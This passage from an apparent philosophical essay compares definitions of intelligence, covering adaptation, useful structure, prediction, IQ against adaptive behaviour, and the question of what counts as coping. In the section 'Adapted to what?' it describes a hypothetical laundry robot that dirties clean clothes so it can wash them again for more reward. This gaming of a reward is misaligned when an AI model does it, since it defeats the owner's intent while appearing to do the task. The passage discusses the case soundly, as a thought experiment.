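Reach is roughly the share of 1,000 test environments, each with up to four irrelevant features, that an agent could cope with. If the berries now come with or without spots, the bird that learned the rule can ignore the spots, but the bird with the table has no entry for a spotted red berry. Learning the table also takes 50% more energy than learning the rule, on the most optimistic assumptions about a computer's energy use.

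However, the rule and the table contain the same amount of useful information, so the important difference between them shows in how widely each applies. The example supports requiring breadth at least as much as it supports examining a system's internal workings. Block's table also has a sensible entry for every conversation, so it is neither random nor brittle. The new definition can exclude it only by requiring compression and limited resources, as Wang's definition excludes it by requiring that resources be insufficient.

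The proposal does differ from Wang's over systems that have stopped learning. Such a system gains no new structure but can still use the structure it acquired earlier, so *Intelligence as Useful Structure* can count it as intelligent. This fits what most people would say about a surgeon who is no longer improving. The drawback is that the proposal requires measuring how much of the system's information is useful. This is easy with two bits and very hard with a brain, and *Intelligence as Useful Structure* acknowledges that the problem is still open.

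### Prediction as a rival definition

Useful structure consists largely of information for making predictions, and some researchers define intelligence as prediction. Chen prefers this definition partly because adaptation, as a response to present conditions, seems to leave out planning. One family might move out of a valley because they foresee a flood, while another moves after their house floods. Both end up in a dry house, but most people would say the first family acted more intelligently.

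Chen instead defines intelligence as the ability to make accurate predictions and gain something from them. Accurate prediction isn't enough, since a weather-forecasting program isn't intelligent. And if two people expect rain but only one takes an umbrella, we want to say that the one with the umbrella acted more sensibly. The benefit has to come from the prediction, so a gambler's lucky win doesn't count. In another example, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls, and the other reserves the olive presses cheaply and makes a fortune by renting them out. Chen considers the second person more intelligent because she gained more from the same prediction.

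Chen distinguishes spontaneous prediction, such as planning a route to a museum, from reactive prediction, such as seeing a truck coming and jumping aside. Chen also divides the ability to benefit into thinking of possible actions and judging how good their results would be. Chen concludes that the AI agents now common in business lack some of these abilities and so aren't intelligent. The claim about planning is hard to accept because GPT-6 Astra wrote down plans for the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. It is less clear whether a model has any benefit of its own to pursue.

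A defender of adaptation can answer the charge about planning with an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, describes Dennett's "tower" of creatures, which adapt in increasingly sophisticated ways:

- Darwinian creatures adapt only through natural selection.
- Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error during their lives.
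- Popperian creatures can try out actions internally and reject the bad ones before doing anything.
- Gregorian creatures use language and other social tools to benefit from what others have discovered.

If intelligence is adaptation, then planning is a way of adapting early. A woman about to walk across a frozen lake pictures the ice cracking and takes the road instead. A homeostat has to fail before it changes its settings, but she changes her plan after only imagining a failure. This account works as long as a change of plan counts as adaptation, and it should, because the plan comes from experience and helps the planner reach a goal. Adaptive capacity was always supposed to cover circumstances that a system has not yet met.

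Defining intelligence as prediction has the same problem with simple creatures. Godfrey-Smith adds to Dennett's tower "Humean" creatures, which can learn that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. Researchers have found this kind of learning in a nematode worm with only 302 nerve cells. When the worm predicts food and then finds it, the worm has benefited from an accurate prediction. Chen could also require spontaneous prediction, but would then have to say how much of it is enough, just as supporters of adaptation have to say how much breadth is enough.

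The two definitions classify the homeostat differently. It adapts without predicting anything, because it takes its new settings from random numbers. Chen's definition excludes it, as ordinary usage does. But people sometimes adapt in a similar way. An electrician facing an unfamiliar fault may swap one part after another without knowing which is faulty, and still learn enough from the results to repair the next machine quickly.

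Prediction may be better seen as part of the explanation of how people adapt. Chen accepts something like this, since one advantage Chen claims for prediction is that it explains how the abilities in other definitions work. This again raises the question of whether intelligence is a capacity or whatever makes that capacity possible. Block argues briefly that if a certain cognitive structure explained why intelligent creatures respond sensibly, we should identify intelligence with that structure. Temperature is a good precedent, since physicists identified it with something about the motion of molecules rather than with the power to expand mercury. But Block also doubts that intelligent people and Martians must share any single kind of processing. If many kinds of processing can produce adaptability, the capacity itself may be all that intelligent systems have in common.

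### IQ and everyday life

If coping well with everyday life were the same thing as intelligence, people's scores for the two should agree closely. Clinicians measure both when they diagnose an intellectual disability, looking for serious difficulties in intellectual functioning and in adaptive behaviour, both beginning before adulthood. Adaptive behaviour means the skills people need to live independently. These include conceptual skills such as using money, social skills such as making friends, and practical skills such as dressing and cooking safely.

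Edgar Doll developed the first scale for adaptive behaviour in the 1930s, and the main American professional association added adaptive behaviour to its definition of intellectual disability in 1959. Someone with a low IQ who holds a job and runs a household therefore shouldn't receive the diagnosis.

IQ and adaptive behaviour scores correlate only moderately, at roughly 0.5. An IQ of 70 is 30 points below average. If the relationship is the same at all levels, people with that IQ will on average score only about 15 points below average for adaptive behaviour, on a scale that also has an average of 100. Many of them will score much higher or lower than that.

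This is good evidence against equating intelligence, as IQ tests measure it, with managing well in daily life. It is much weaker evidence about adaptive capacity, which is the ability to handle new circumstances. The scales for adaptive behaviour usually record what a person typically does in their present circumstances, as reported by a parent or carer. A teenager who could easily learn to cook may get a low score because his father makes every meal. A young woman may get credit for taking the bus to work after months of training, but be unable to find another way there when the route changes.

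Gignac and Szodorai make a related distinction between a person's maximal capacity and typical behaviour. They cite a correlation of only about 0.45 between intelligence and typical intellectual engagement (how much people usually seek out and enjoy thinking). So even in purely intellectual matters, people with similar abilities differ a great deal in how much they use them. For example, a clinician could test adaptive capacity in everyday life by giving people an unfamiliar cooker or closing their usual route, and seeing how quickly they cope.

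### Adapted to what?

Anyone who scores adaptation has to decide what counts as coping. Suppose a student joins a club whose members all drink dangerous amounts of alcohol. Drinking with them helps him fit in and looks adaptive over a term, but refusing looks adaptive over thirty years because it protects his liver, even though he loses friends. Fitting into a harmful environment can therefore be a mistake. The student could also leave the club or persuade the others to drink less, which Sternberg would count as adaptation too, but he has to know what he wants before he can choose among these options.

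*Intelligence as Useful Structure* measures adaptation against a goal, which the researcher has to specify because physics doesn't supply one. The goal might be survival for an animal or an assigned task for a machine. The same change can be adaptive for one goal and harmful for another. Chen imagines a laundry robot that gets a reward for cleaning dirty clothes. It dirties clean clothes so it can wash them again, which earns it more reward but goes against its owner's wishes.

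Chen thinks such behaviour conflicts with our ordinary idea of intelligence. But a salesman who exploits a badly designed bonus scheme in the same way may be very intelligent. His employer objects to what he is trying to do.

Measuring adaptation against a person's own goals also helps explain self-sacrifice, which Chen says the adaptation view can't do. If adapting meant surviving, a mother who gave her daughter the last place in a lifeboat would have failed to adapt. Judged by her own goals, she may have succeeded, because her daughter's life mattered more to her than her own. Chen's definition handles the case in much the same way, by letting a person value something above themselves, so self-sacrifice gives no reason to prefer prediction to adaptation.

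The danger of being so flexible about goals is that we can nearly always find one afterwards that makes a person's behaviour look successful. A man who gambles away his savings might say that he only wanted some excitement. To avoid this, we need evidence of what he wanted before he started gambling, such as what he told his wife the money was for.

Another objection is that defining intelligence by success makes it true by definition that intelligence brings success, which we normally treat as an open question. A village might choose a treasurer because he isn't clever enough to hide a theft, and a cleverer man would then lose the job because of his intelligence. *The Evolution of the Human Mind* observes that almost all animal species have been well adapted without being highly intelligent. This is a sensible claim about evolution, but it would be a contradiction if "intelligent" meant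 "well adapted".

The complaint is serious for universal intelligence. An agent can have bad luck in particular environments, but a more intelligent agent by definition earns more total reward. If intelligence is instead defined as adaptive capacity, it may not be beneficial, even though each act of adaptation is beneficial by definition. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and children need many years of care while they learn. In surroundings that never changed, an animal born with the right habits would do better than one that had to spend its youth learning them.
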